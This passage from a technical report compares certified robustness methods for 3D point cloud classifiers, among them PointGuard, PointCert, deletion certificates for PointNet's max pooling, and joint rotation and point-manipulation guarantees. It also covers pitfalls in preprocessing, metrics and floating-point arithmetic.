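Matching the methods on accuracy without an attack is reasonable, because that is the accuracy users get in normal use. But k and m each trade this accuracy against robustness, and comparing a single setting of each can make either method look ineffective. It would be better to vary both and report, for each number of altered points, the best certified accuracy each method reaches while keeping accuracy on unaltered clouds at or above a fixed level. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of groups from 200 to 800. More groups lowered accuracy without an attack but kept certified accuracy above zero for more altered points, and a smaller k has the same effect in PointGuard.

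A fair comparison would also require both methods to use the same clouds, training objects and number of training steps on sub-clouds. The number of points per cloud matters a great deal because, for sub-clouds of fixed size, both ceilings are roughly proportional to it. PointCert's 50 altered points are 0.5% of a cloud of 10,000, while PointGuard's 30 are 1.5% of a cloud of 2,048. A cloud of 1,024 points makes only 41 groups of about 25, which lowers PointCert's ceiling to 10 modified points and PointGuard's to 27. The ceilings are lower still for sparser objects, such as distant cars in a LiDAR scan. Zhang and colleagues write that PointCert remains ahead when all clouds are reduced to the size used in earlier work, but they give no figures for this.

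PointCert has advantages that such a comparison might not show. It labels 400 sub-clouds instead of 10,000, which took less than 0.51 seconds per object, and it never abstains. Its certificate is also always correct, while up to one in 10,000 of PointGuard's may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees insufficient for systems that classify objects constantly. A car that labels 50 objects ten times a second makes 10,000 classifications in 20 seconds. But PointGuard can reduce its error probability with little effect on the lead it can prove. With a unanimous vote of 10,000 sub-clouds, that lead is 0.997 at an error probability of one in 10,000 and 0.996 at one in ten million. The smaller amount of labelling is therefore a stronger argument for PointCert than the certainty of its guarantee.

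### Work since 2023

As of October 2026, no later method appears to have improved on these two certificates for added, deleted and modified points. Zhang and colleagues adapted an image certificate based on keeping a few random pixels and blanking out the rest. On point clouds, it performed about as well as their PointGuard baseline, but it covers only modified points.

FreqCert, from *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, also votes over sub-clouds, but it targets small displacements of all points. It would not work against added points, because a single added point changes the neighbour graph that determines the sub-clouds and may reassign points anywhere in the cloud. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for better hash functions. A hash that kept a modified point in its old group would halve τ, but the hash is computed only from the new coordinates,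 which the attacker chooses.

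## Max pooling, critical points and what deletion can change

Voting over sub-clouds certifies deletions for any base classifier because the proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works. PointNet's max pooling allows a different proof, which applies to a single network without a vote. The network's output depends only on the points that supply the maximum value of at least one feature, so deleting any of the other points doesn't change the output.

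### The critical point theorem

Take a PointNet without T-Nets, f(P) = γ(u), where u is the vector of K pooled features and uⱼ is the maximum of hⱼ(p) over all points p in P. Qi and colleagues prove two statements about it:

- Every cloud P has a critical set C and an upper-bound shape N such that f(T) = f(P) for every cloud T that contains C and lies within N.
- C has at most K points.

For each feature, we pick one point of P that attains the maximum, and let C be the set of these points. C has at most K members, and fewer if a point is picked for more than one feature. Let N be the set of all positions p in space with hⱼ(p) ≤ uⱼ for every feature j. If T contains C, its pooled features are at least as large as those of P, and if T lies within N, they are at most as large. When both conditions hold, the pooled features of T and P are equal, so γ receives the same input.

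Here is an example with five points and three features:

| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| c | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| d | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| e | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The critical set is {a, b, c}. Deleting d, e or both leaves the maxima unchanged, and so does adding any number of points with features such as (0.8, 0.8, 0.2). Deleting point a lowers the maximum of feature 1 to 0.7.

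The usual PointNet pools K = 1,024 features from 1,024 points, so the limit of K critical points allows every point to be critical. Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, counted the critical points of 1,000 test objects and typically found 450 to 500 among each object's 2,048 points.

The two T-Nets also max-pool 1,024 features each. The theorem extends to them if T also keeps the critical points of both T-Nets (up to 3,072 points in all) and no added point raises a maximum in any of the three poolings.

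The theorem alone does not certify robustness against an attacker, because it covers only deletions that leave the critical set intact, and an attacker can delete critical points.

### Random and chosen deletions

When Qi and colleagues deleted half of the points at random, PointNet's accuracy fell by only 3.8 percentage points. They attribute this to the critical set, but the theorem can't fully explain it. If 23% of the points are critical, ten random deletions miss all of them only about 7% of the time, and deleting half of the cloud practically never does. A more likely reason is that random deletion thins the surface evenly, so when a critical point is lost, a neighbour with almost the same feature values usually takes its place.

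An attacker can delete the replacements too. Wicker and Kwiatkowska's attack computes the critical set and deletes its points one at a time, skipping any deletion that would raise the network's confidence in the right label. It then recomputes the critical set and continues. Once the label changes, it restores every point whose deletion was unnecessary. The table gives PointNet's accuracy on 200 objects per dataset. On KITTI, PointNet had to distinguish cars, trucks and other objects in real scans.

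| Points deleted | ModelNet40, random | ModelNet40, chosen | KITTI, random | KITTI, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 82.5% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| 25% | 79.4% | 17.9% | 72.5% | 49.5% |
| 50% | 78.2% | 4.1% | 72.0% | 37.5% |
| 75% | 74.3% | 0% | 68.5% | 0% |

In one case, deleting 32 of 2,048 points made PointNet label a person as a plant. (The abstract's claim that deleting 6.5% of the input can reduce accuracy to 0% refers to VoxNet, a network that works on a grid of small cubes.)

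Wicker and Kwiatkowska also give a proof that their attack finds the smallest successful deletion if it tries every order of the critical points. The proof has a gap, because two points might each raise the confidence when deleted alone but change the label when deleted together, and the printed algorithm would skip both.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, choose points by their effect on the classification loss. Deletion is all or nothing, so it has no gradient. They replace it with a gradual movement towards the object's centre, where a point says little about the shape. With L for the loss and r for the distance from the centre, a point's saliency is

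s = −(∂L/∂r) · r².

The attack deletes the five points with the highest saliency, recomputes the scores and repeats. These are the accuracies on ModelNet40 after 200 of 1,024 points have gone:

| Network | Random | Critical points that supply the most features | Highest saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.7% | 58.1% | 44.3% |
| PointNet++ | about 88% or more | not applicable | 58.5% |
| DGCNN | about 89% or more | not applicable | 64.2% |

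Counting features works less well than saliency, probably because the count doesn't measure how far each feature will fall or how much γ depends on that feature.

No method could give this PointNet a certified accuracy above 44.3% for 200 deletions. But some of these label changes are reasonable, because the deleted points tend to form clusters, such as the base of a lamp. Zheng and colleagues note that people also take some of the remaining clouds for other objects. A certificate for so many deletions would therefore sometimes guarantee a label that no longer fits the remaining points.

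Later work kept this approach. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023), saliency attacks that drop 100 or 200 points have become popular tests. The survey also describes an attack that combines each point's pre-pooling features with the gradient for the correct label. Moving a point does more damage than deleting it, because moving it adds new features as well as removing the old ones. The attack in *Less Is More* needed to move only about 34 points.

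### A certificate for deletions

The theorem's proof can be turned into a certificate that also covers critical points. This certificate appears to be unpublished, so the derivation and example are original to this report, and no experiment has tested them.

For each feature j, sort the values of all points from largest to smallest and call them vⱼ(1), vⱼ(2) and so on. An attacker who deletes at most r points must leave at least one of the r + 1 points with the largest values. The pooled feature after the attack, uⱼ′, therefore satisfies

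vⱼ(r+1) ≤ uⱼ′ ≤ vⱼ(1).

Bound propagation then passes these K intervals through the classification head γ. If the resulting bounds prove that the correct class scores higher than every other class, deleting up to r points cannot change the label. The certificate is deterministic, like PointCert's, and one pass through the head covers every possible choice of deleted points.

In the example, suppose "chair" leads "table" by u₁ + u₂ − u₃ − 0.5, which is 0.6 for the complete cloud.

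| Deletions | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Lowest lead the intervals allow | Lowest lead an attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The certificate covers one deletion, but the label survives any two. The −0.3 comes from a combination of feature values that no attacker can produce. Lowering feature 1 to 0.5 requires deleting a and c, and lowering feature 2 to 0.3 requires deleting b and d, but feature 3 stays at 0.6 only if c remains.

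This looseness is much worse in a real PointNet. With 1,024 features and about 475 critical points, each critical point supplies the maximum for about two features on average. Deleting it lowers only those, but the intervals for a single deletion allow all 1,024 to fall at once. Without special training, the method would probably certify very few deletions, if any. Training the head on these intervals might help, as provable training does for small shifts.

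An exact answer for one deletion takes only about 475 runs of the head, one for each critical point. Two deletions require over 110,000 runs, and ten would require more than 10²⁰. As a compromise, an integer program could give each point a variable that is 0 if the point is deleted and 1 if it stays. This would exclude impossible combinations like the one above but take longer to solve.

T-Nets would invalidate the intervals, because a deletion can change the alignment matrix and with it the features of every remaining point.

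### Why additions are harder

When an attacker deletes points, the values of the remaining points limit how far each feature can fall. An added point p changes feature j to max(uⱼ, hⱼ(p)), and the only limit on how far the feature can rise is the largest value hⱼ takes anywhere the attacker may place a point. In the example, one new point with features (0.1, 0.1, 1.4) reduces the lead to 0.9 + 0.8 − 1.4 − 0.5 = −0.2.

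One point can also raise many features at once. The intervals for one added point are therefore as wide as those for a hundred, so they can't show that a small attack is harmless.

For one added point, a verifier could divide the permitted space into small cells and bound all features jointly in each cell. A cube with edges of length 2 contains a million cells that are 0.02 wide. Two added points would require checking about half a trillion pairs of cells.

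Another option is to restrict the head. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) does this for malware detection, where attackers hide malicious code by adding harmless code. Added elements can raise max-pooled features but not lower them, so the attack succeeds only if raising a feature lowers the malware score. The paper uses a linear head with no negative weights, which prevents this. None of its five attacks evaded the detector, even with up to 100 added code fragments.

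The same construction would work for a PointNet that only decides whether an object is a pedestrian. No added points could lower the pedestrian score, and the lowest score that the deletion intervals allow would be the head's output at the intervals' lower ends. But no feature could count as evidence against a pedestrian, and an attacker could still cause false alarms. The guarantee also does not extend to 40 classes, because added points can raise another class's score above that of the correct class.

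### Average, median and sorted pooling

Other pooling functions limit the influence of a single point more tightly. Feature 1 in the example has the values 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3:

| Pooling | All five points | After any one deletion | After adding a point with value 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 5 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.475 to 0.625 | 1.3 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.6 | 0.6 |

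Average pooling has no critical set, since almost every deletion changes the result slightly. Adding a point to a cloud of 1,024 moves the average by only 1/1,025 of the new point's distance from the old average. Extreme values barely change the median.

These advantages may not help against an attacker who shifts every point slightly, which is the threat studied in the two main papers on pooling. Lorenz and colleagues trained PointNets in three ways and certified them against shifts of up to 0.01 in every coordinate. The three ways include adversarial training, which uses attacked examples, and provable training, which minimises the loss under interval bounds. The table shows their results for 64 points.

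| Training | Maximum: accuracy | Maximum: certified ratio | Average: accuracy | Average: certified ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.7% | 0% | 81.9% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 22.2% | 80.1% | 47.7% |
| Provable | 77.6% | 91.4% | 72.7% | 85.3% |

They conclude that max pooling is the best choice for accuracy and provable robustness. Provable training with max pooling also worked for 2,048 points, with a certified ratio of 94.9%.

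Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) reach the opposite conclusion in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*. They trained PointNets adversarially and attacked them with shifts of up to 0.05 per coordinate. Accuracy under attack was 16.1% with max pooling, 7.5% with median pooling and 25.1% with sum pooling, which for clouds of a fixed size is average pooling multiplied by a constant.

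Both studies can be right, because they used different training and measurements. In Lorenz and colleagues' study, average pooling also did better than max pooling under adversarial training, with certified ratios of 43.7% and 3.2% at 256 points. Part of that gap comes from the verifier, which handles averages exactly but has to approximate maxima. Sun and colleagues' attack involves no such approximation, and sum pooling still did better against it, so max pooling probably is weaker under adversarial training. With provable training, max pooling did better. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to the interval bounds used in training, which are less precise for averages. Max pooling is therefore a good choice for networks trained to be certified but a poor one for those trained only on attacks. Neither study tested deletions or additions.

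Sun and colleagues proposed DeepSym, which sorts the values of each feature and passes the sorted list through learned layers. The maximum, the average and the median are all weighted sums of such a list, so the network can learn a compromise between them. DeepSym reached 47.0% accuracy under attack, 28.5 percentage points more than max pooling. A stronger attack might lower this. DUP-Net, for example, had 84.5% accuracy under an older attack but 0% under one that Sun and colleagues designed for it.

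Max pooling does well when points go missing at random. In *Robust Pooling through the Data Mode* (2021), it was the most robust option until 70% of the points were gone, after which pooling functions meant to find a feature's most common value did better. Ben-Shabat, Lindenbaum and Fischer (2017), in *3D Point Cloud Classification and Segmentation using 3D Modified Fisher Vector Representation*, combine the sum, maximum and minimum because the sum alone loses information about a finite set of points. Every point contributes to the sum, so this combination has no set of points that can be deleted without changing the pooled feature.

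### What fails for networks with neighbour graphs

The theorem requires that a point's features depend on that point alone. In DGCNN they also depend on its nearest neighbours, which breaks several parts of the argument:

- Deleting a point that supplies no maximum can still change the output, because the point may be a neighbour of one that does.
- A deletion can raise a pooled feature. The deleted neighbour's place goes to the next nearest point, which may produce a larger value. The upper limit in the deletion certificate is then wrong.
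- An added point can lower a feature by displacing a neighbour, so a head without negative weights no longer guarantees that additions can't reduce a score.
- There is no fixed upper-bound shape, because the effect of a new point depends on which neighbourhoods it enters.

At most K points still supply the maxima in the final pooling layer, but T must also contain their neighbours, their neighbours' neighbours and so on through all layers to preserve their features. With 20 neighbours per point, three layers can reach up to 8,000 points, more than the whole cloud contains. PointNet++ has a similar problem because a deletion can change which points it picks as the centres of its groups.

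The theorem fails for these networks, but that does not make them more fragile. After the deletion of 200 chosen points, DGCNN kept 64.2% accuracy, compared with 44.3% for PointNet. Zheng and colleagues suspect that DGCNN's local and global features compensate for the missing points.

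## Covering rotation and point manipulation at the same time

A parked car can face any direction, and an attacker can also add a few points to its scan. None of the certificates described so far covers both changes. A certificate for altered points no longer holds if the car is turned even slightly, and a rotation certificate no longer holds if even one point is added.

The joint threat is an attacker who alters up to r points and rotates the resulting cloud P′ by any rotation R. (Rotating first gives the same set of clouds.) Two separate proofs for the original cloud P are not enough. Suppose one covers z-rotations of P up to 60° and the other covers 30 altered points. Neither covers a cloud with one added point that is also turned by 10°, because the rotation proof applies only to P. The gap closes if the classifier f is invariant on every cloud, since then

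f(RP′) = f(P′) = f(P).

The first step uses invariance and the second uses the certificate for altered points. A joint guarantee therefore needs a voting scheme that is itself invariant. The constructions for PointGuard and PointCert below appear to be unpublished, and no experiment has tested them.

### PointGuard with an invariant base classifier

PointGuard's vote is invariant whenever its base classifier is. Every sub-cloud of RP is the rotated copy of exactly one sub-cloud of P, and PointGuard draws each with the same probability, 1/C(n, k). Drawing and rotating therefore commute: if S is a random sub-cloud of P, then a random sub-cloud of RP has the same distribution as RS. For an invariant base classifier h and any label y,

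Pr[h(RS) = y] = Pr[h(S) = y].

The vote shares and the certified perturbation size stay the same. With 2,048 points and k = 16, a lead above 0.42 certifies the prediction against any 30 modified points combined with any rotation. Certifying against 30 modified points alone requires the same lead.

The small sub-clouds make exact rotation invariance easier. Sixteen points have only 120 pairwise distances, so a base classifier can use all of them. This is impractical for 1,024 points.

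PCA alignment also works if PointGuard draws the sub-clouds first and then aligns each one separately. In the earlier example, ten added points turned a cloud of 1,000 points by 24°. Aligning before drawing would pass this turn on to every sub-cloud, whereas drawing first limits the effect to the roughly 15% of 16-point sub-clouds that contain at least one added point. The same applies to surface normals estimated from neighbouring points.

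An ordinary base classifier can give the same guarantee if PointGuard turns each sub-cloud by its own uniformly random rotation. As in smoothing over all rotations, turning the object then leaves the vote shares unchanged. Each sub-cloud's vote is now split among several labels, but losing a sub-cloud still takes at most one vote from the winner, so the required leads are the same. PointGuard would also have to stop rounding its limits to whole numbers of sub-clouds, which would have a negligible effect. The random rotations take almost no extra computation, but the base classifier has to recognise objects from 16 points in any orientation.

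It is unknown how many objects would keep a large enough lead. Liu and colleagues certified 69.7% against 30 modified points, but they used an ordinary PointNet. With 1,024 points, PaRI-Conv lost less than two percentage points by giving up orientation. The loss is probably larger with 16 points, because the shape is much harder to recognise.

### Why rotation breaks PointCert

PointCert assigns each point to a group by hashing the text of its coordinates with MD5. A rotation of 0.01° about the vertical axis moves (0.5, 0, 0) to about (0.49999999, 0.00008727, 0), and the new text has an unrelated hash. With 400 groups, each point has a 1 in 400 chance of staying in the same group, so only about 25 of 10,000 points do. A rotation-invariant base classifier doesn't help, because the groups now contain different points. The certificate treats the rotation as a modification of nearly 10,000 points,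 and PointCert can certify at most 100 modified points.

Sensor jitter has the same effect, because two scans of a motionless object differ in the last digits of their coordinates, which is enough to reassign every point. PointGuard's certificate doesn't cover jitter either, but jitter only slightly changes the shape of its sub-clouds, so a base classifier that tolerates small shifts would give nearly the same votes.

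In practice the predicted label will usually stay the same, because the new groups are still practically random samples of about 25 points from the same object. With an invariant base classifier, a class that wins with 330 of 400 votes would typically gain or lose around ten. But each rotation angle produces a new grouping, and a deterministic certificate has to cover all of them.

### What a rotation-proof assignment would need

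The hash would need an input that doesn't change when the object rotates. As with MD5, that input should also depend on as few other points as possible and give groups of similar size.

These requirements conflict. Rotations about a centre can move a point to any position at the same distance from that centre, so this distance is the only invariant a single point provides. Hashing it requires a centre that the attacker can't move. Moving one point shifts the centroid, which changes all the distances. The sensor's position is fixed, but a car turns about its own axis, which changes its points' distances from the sensor.

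Even with a known centre, the distances need rounding because a computed rotation changes their last digits. If the error is at most 0.0000001 and the hash uses steps of 0.0001, about 0.2% of the points, or 20 in 10,000, lie close enough to a boundary to change groups, and the certificate would have to count them as modified. Jitter of 0.01 would require steps much wider than 0.01. In an object of radius 1, the rounded distances would then have fewer than 100 different values, too few to fill 400 groups.

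A point's distance to its nearest neighbour can be computed without a centre, but adding a point can change this distance for other points. In three dimensions, one point can be the nearest neighbour of at most 12 others. An added point joins one group and can move up to 12 other points to different groups, so it affects up to 25 groups. With 400 groups, even a unanimous vote would certify at most 8 added or deleted points, or 4 modified ones, compared with 200 and 100 under MD5.

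Zhang and colleagues reject grouping points by their index in the list, because a point cloud is an unordered set. Rotation would not change the indices, but reordering the file would reassign every point.

### Any rotation plus small shifts

A published joint certificate covers a weaker attacker, who rotates the object and moves its points slightly. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, start from ordinary smoothing with Gaussian noise on the coordinates, which certifies every cloud within a total displacement ρ of P. If the smoothed classifier is also rotation-invariant, its label holds for all rotated copies of those clouds too. They call this an orbit-based certificate, because a cloud's orbit is the set of all its rotated copies. To check whether the certificate covers an altered cloud, one finds the rotation that brings the cloud closest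 to P and compares the remaining displacement with ρ. If the points of the two clouds correspond one to one, a singular value decomposition gives this rotation directly.

Smoothing preserves the invariance of the base classifier because Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction. Schuchardt and Günnemann make PointNet and DGCNN invariant by averaging over PCA poses, which fails when two principal components have exactly equal variance. Smoothing also removes this weakness because the noise makes the variances differ with probability 1, so the exact vote is invariant even for a perfectly square table.

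In their ModelNet40 experiment, Schuchardt and Günnemann moved the points by a total of 0.1 and then turned the object about a random axis. They used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Ordinary smoothing certified almost nothing at 2°, while the share certified by the orbit-based method stayed the same up to 10°, the largest angle tested. The theorem covers all angles. The failure at 2° is easy to explain:

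- The clouds have an average norm of 19.17, so a turn of 2° about a random axis displaces the points by a total of about 0.55.
- Even 10,000 unanimous votes certify only 3.2 × 0.1 = 0.32.

The certificate therefore covers rotations of any angle, but ρ does not increase. The usual limits of coordinate noise still apply, so the certificate does not cover points that are moved far away, added or deleted.

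Knowing that a classifier is rotation-invariant can also increase the certified displacement. Schuchardt and Günnemann derive a certificate for rotation that is stronger than the orbit-based one. The worst case in ordinary smoothing is a classifier that separates two labels by a flat boundary in the space of all clouds. That classifier isn't rotation-invariant, so the proof can exclude it. For translation, they also prove that the orbit-based certificate is already the best possible one based on the vote shares and the invariance.

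The stronger certificate makes a large difference only when the noise is much larger than the object. In one two-dimensional example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the whole cloud has a norm of 0.01. With a vote share of 80%, the stronger certificate raises the certified change in the cloud's scale from a total displacement of about 0.4 to 0.73. A usable classifier can't tolerate so much noise relative to the object. Accuracy stayed above 50% only for standard deviations up to about 0.25, which is tiny compared with a norm of 19.17. In the rotation experiments with a standard deviation of 0.1, the stronger certificate didn't cover any altered clouds that the simpler one missed, so the simpler method is the sensible choice.

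### Measuring distance after the best alignment

The orbit-based certificate leaves open whether a rotated cloud should count as a small change. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, argue that it should whenever the correct answer is known to stay the same or rotate with the input. For example, a quarter turn can move the end points of a rod from (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), a total displacement of 2. Bending one end by 0.1 gives a displacement of only 0.1, although it changes the rod's shape and the quarter turn doesn't.

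They set three requirements for a better distance:

- It is the same for all rotated copies of the altered input.
- It never exceeds the original distance, so small measurement errors still count as small.
- It is the largest distance that meets the other two requirements, so it doesn't treat different shapes as equal without need.

The only distance that satisfies all three is the smallest value of d(P, RP′) over all rotations R, where d is the original distance. It is 0 for the turned rod. Using the perturbation size η for d gives the joint threat defined above, a cloud that some rotation brings to within r altered points of P. Finding that rotation may be difficult, but certifying an invariant classifier doesn't require it.

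A similar correction applies to outputs that should rotate, such as a car's heading. If the car turns by 30°, a robust prediction turns by 30° too. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore undo the rotation of the output before measuring how far it has changed.

Schuchardt and colleagues prove that a model with the same symmetries as the task is robust under the new definition exactly when it is robust under the old one, so existing certificates still apply to it. Their general condition for randomized smoothing requires both the random copies and the rule that turns their predictions into an answer to rotate with the input. PointGuard's random sub-clouds meet this condition, but PointCert's hashed groups fail the corresponding requirement.

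The experiments support only part of this. On ModelNet40, Schuchardt and colleagues smoothed ordinary PointNet and DGCNN classifiers, which ignore the order of the points but not their orientation, so the certificates don't extend to rotated clouds. They tested rotation on a different task, predicting the forces on the atoms in a molecule. The average certified bound on the change in the predicted forces was 2 to 13 times smaller than the model's average error, but it covers only total displacements of up to 2 femtometres, about a fifty-thousandth of the distance between two bonded atoms.

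The definition also depends on knowing which rotations preserve the correct label. Schuchardt and colleagues point out that a rotation-invariant distance can't distinguish a 6 from a 9. The 2022 experiments nevertheless include rotation-invariant classifiers for handwritten digits. The certificates for these classifiers are valid, but they guarantee that a digit keeps the same label when turned upside down.

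### Which combinations give a joint guarantee

r is the certified perturbation size for the given cloud. An asterisk marks combinations that appear to be unpublished. The PointGuard and Gaussian noise guarantees are probabilistic, and the others are deterministic.

| Voting scheme | Base classifier | Rotations covered | Point changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Exactly invariant | All | None |
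| PointGuard | Ordinary | None | Any r altered points |
| PointGuard* | Exactly invariant | All | Any r altered points |
| PointGuard with a random rotation of each sub-cloud* | Any | All | Any r altered points |
| PointGuard* | Invariant to the 60 rotations of an icosahedron | Those 60 | Any r altered points |
| PointCert with MD5 | Any | None | Any r altered points |
| PointCert with a hash of the nearest-neighbour distance* | Exactly invariant | All, apart from rounding | At most 8 added or deleted points, or 4 modified ones, with 400 groups |
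| Gaussian noise on the coordinates | Ordinary | About 1° at a standard deviation of 0.1, less if points also move | Small total displacement |
| Gaussian noise on the coordinates | Exactly invariant | All | Small total displacement |

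## Checking a certificate: preprocessing, metrics, arithmetic and cost

A proof about a voting scheme or a network applies only to its mathematical description. The program that runs in a car also normalises the scan, rounds its numbers and has to finish before the next scan arrives. Anyone who relies on a certified model therefore has to check every step from the raw points to the label, as well as what the published percentages measure.

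### Preprocessing

Most classifiers subtract the cloud's mean from every point and then divide by the distance of the farthest point, so the object fits in a unit sphere. Both steps use all the points, so changing one point can move all the others.

Take 1,000 points in a unit sphere, with their mean at the centre and the farthest point at distance 1. An attacker adds a point at (10, 0, 0).

- The mean moves by 10/1,001, so centring shifts every point by about 0.01.
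- The added point is now 9.99 from the mean, so scaling divides every coordinate by 9.99.
- A point at (1, 0, 0) ends up at about (0.099, 0, 0), and the whole object shrinks to a tenth of its size.

The perturbation size is 1 for the raw clouds and 1,001 for the normalised ones, because the normalised clouds have no points in common. A certificate for 30 points that starts from the normalised cloud therefore doesn't cover this attack. Against PointCert, the attacker doesn't need an outlier. Adding a point at distance 1 shifts the mean by 0.001, which changes the text of the coordinates, so MD5 reassigns nearly every point.

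Farthest point sampling has the same problem. Suppose a program samples three of the points 0, 3, 4, 6 and 8 on a line, starting from 0. It picks 8, the farthest, and then 4. If an attacker adds a point at 12, the program picks 12 and then 6 instead, so one added point changes two of the three sampled points.

Outlier removal can multiply the effect of an attack, even though it looks like a defence. A common filter computes each point's average distance to its nearest neighbours and deletes the points whose value is more than one standard deviation above the mean. Suppose these values follow a normal curve with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.01. The threshold is then 0.06, and the filter deletes about 160 of 1,000 points. Adding a single point whose nearest neighbours are 9 away raises the threshold to about 0.34, so the filter deletes only that point and keeps the 160 or so it would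 otherwise have deleted.

As with PCA alignment, the remedy is to draw or hash the raw points first and then normalise each sub-cloud on its own. In the example with 1,001 points, only 1.6% of PointGuard's 16-point sub-clouds contain the added point, which the proof already covers. The base classifier has to train on sub-clouds normalised in the same way, and 16 points give only a rough estimate of an object's centre and size. A fixed conversion, such as from metres to another unit, can come before the drawing or hashing because it treats each point separately.

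A simple test that finds most of these leaks is to add one distant point to a raw scan and compare the base classifier's inputs before and after. With PointCert, exactly one group should change. With PointGuard, every sub-cloud made of the same original points should be identical to the last digit.

Preprocessing matters for the other threats too. Rotation does not change the scale factor when a cloud is scaled to a unit sphere, because distances from the mean stay the same, but it can when the cloud is divided by its largest coordinate. A rod from (−1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0) has a largest coordinate of 0.71 after a 45° turn about the vertical axis, so dividing by it would enlarge the rod by 41%. Small shifts can also change the mean and the scale. If every raw point moves by up to 0.0025 of the object's radius, the combined effect can move a normalised point by about 0.01. A certificate for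 shifts of 0.01 after normalisation therefore guarantees robustness only to shifts of about 0.0025 of the radius in the raw scan.

### What the percentages count

Certified accuracy can't exceed the model's accuracy on unaltered clouds, so a higher figure must be a certified ratio. For z-rotations of ±60°, 3DCertify has a certified ratio of 95.7%, which Chu and colleagues convert to a certified accuracy of 81.0%. Their smoothing method, TPC, has a certified ratio of 98.1% and a certified accuracy of 83.8%. TPC is therefore slightly ahead on certified ratio, but comparing 3DCertify's ratio with TPC's accuracy would wrongly put 3DCertify 12 percentage points ahead. It is uncertain which method has the higher certified accuracy, because Lorenz and colleagues certified 88 of their 100 objects with 3DCertify, which is 88% rather than 81.0%.

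The sample is also too small to settle the question. With 88 successes in 100 objects, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 94%. Testing all 2,468 objects would narrow it to about 1.3 points either way. When methods are tested on different samples of 100, a difference of two or three points is very weak evidence that one is better.

Ranges of rotation need the same care, because "5°" can describe at least three sets:

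- Any single rotation of up to 5°.
- Rotations of up to ±5° about each of three axes in turn. This set contains every single rotation of up to 5°, and its corners reach about 8.8°.
- Three angles whose sizes add up to at most 5°, the measure used for 3DeformRS. This allows only 1.7° on each axis if all three are equal.

3DCertify's 49.6% for ±5° about each axis should be compared with TPC's 69.2% for single rotations of up to 10°, not with TPC's 78.5% for single rotations of up to 5°.

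Every result should come with the number of points per cloud. The main rotation results for both methods use 64 points, and a buyer whose clouds have 1,024 can't rely on them. 3DCertify's certified accuracy for z-rotations of ±3° falls from 79.1% with 64 points to 32.3% with 1,024.

### How errors accumulate

On average, up to one in 1,000 of TPC's certificates may be wrong. That would be two or three in a test of 2,468 objects, which hardly affects the published accuracy.

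The error probability matters more for a system that runs all day. The car that labels 50 objects in each of ten LiDAR scans a second issues 500 certificates a second. At an error probability of 0.001, 1,800 of them may be wrong each hour. At PointGuard's default of 0.0001, the figure is 180. These are upper limits, and a wrong certificate does harm only if someone attacks that object successfully.

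Reducing the error probability shrinks the certified radius only modestly. To expect at most one wrong certificate in 1,000 hours of driving, the car would need an error probability of about 6 in 10 billion. For 1,000 unanimous votes with Gaussian smoothing, lowering the error probability to this level reduces the certified radius by about a sixth, from 2.46σ to 2.03σ.

The expected number of errors is the same whether or not they are independent, but dependent errors can come in clusters. If the program restarts its random number generator from the same seed for every scan, it draws the same rotations each time. A parked car looks almost the same from one scan to the next, so one unlucky draw can produce a wrong certificate in all of them. It is worse if an attacker knows the seed, because the error probability applies to a cloud chosen before the draw, and the attacker can search for a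 cloud on which the known draw fails.

The confidence limits also assume that the base classifier labels each copy independently of the others. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives an extreme counterexample, a classifier that returns one label for its first million calls and another afterwards. A more likely fault is a network left in training mode, where batch normalisation rescales each copy's features using the average of the whole batch. Relabelling the same copies in a different order and with a different batch size will reveal this fault, because a correctly configured network should give the same labels.

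### Rounding

Computers store most numbers as floating-point values with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the result can depend on the precision and the order of operations. In an example from *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, so rounding can invalidate them. Voráček and Hein show this for randomized smoothing with a single-number input a = 210/255. Their base classifier checks whether (x − a) + a equals x exactly. This holds for practically every noisy copy of a, because the computer produced those copies by adding noise to a and rounding, but for only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. The classifier can therefore use the last digits to help distinguish the two inputs, although the proof relies on the noise to hide this difference.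 The standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around a, but the label changes at 0, which is 0.82 away.

They also construct an image classifier for which smoothing certifies a radius of 3 on all 1,000 test images, even though every image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, the corrected certificates were almost the same as the usual ones. Their correction takes almost no extra time for images, whose pixels have only 256 possible values. To use it, a point cloud program would first have to round the coordinates to a grid.

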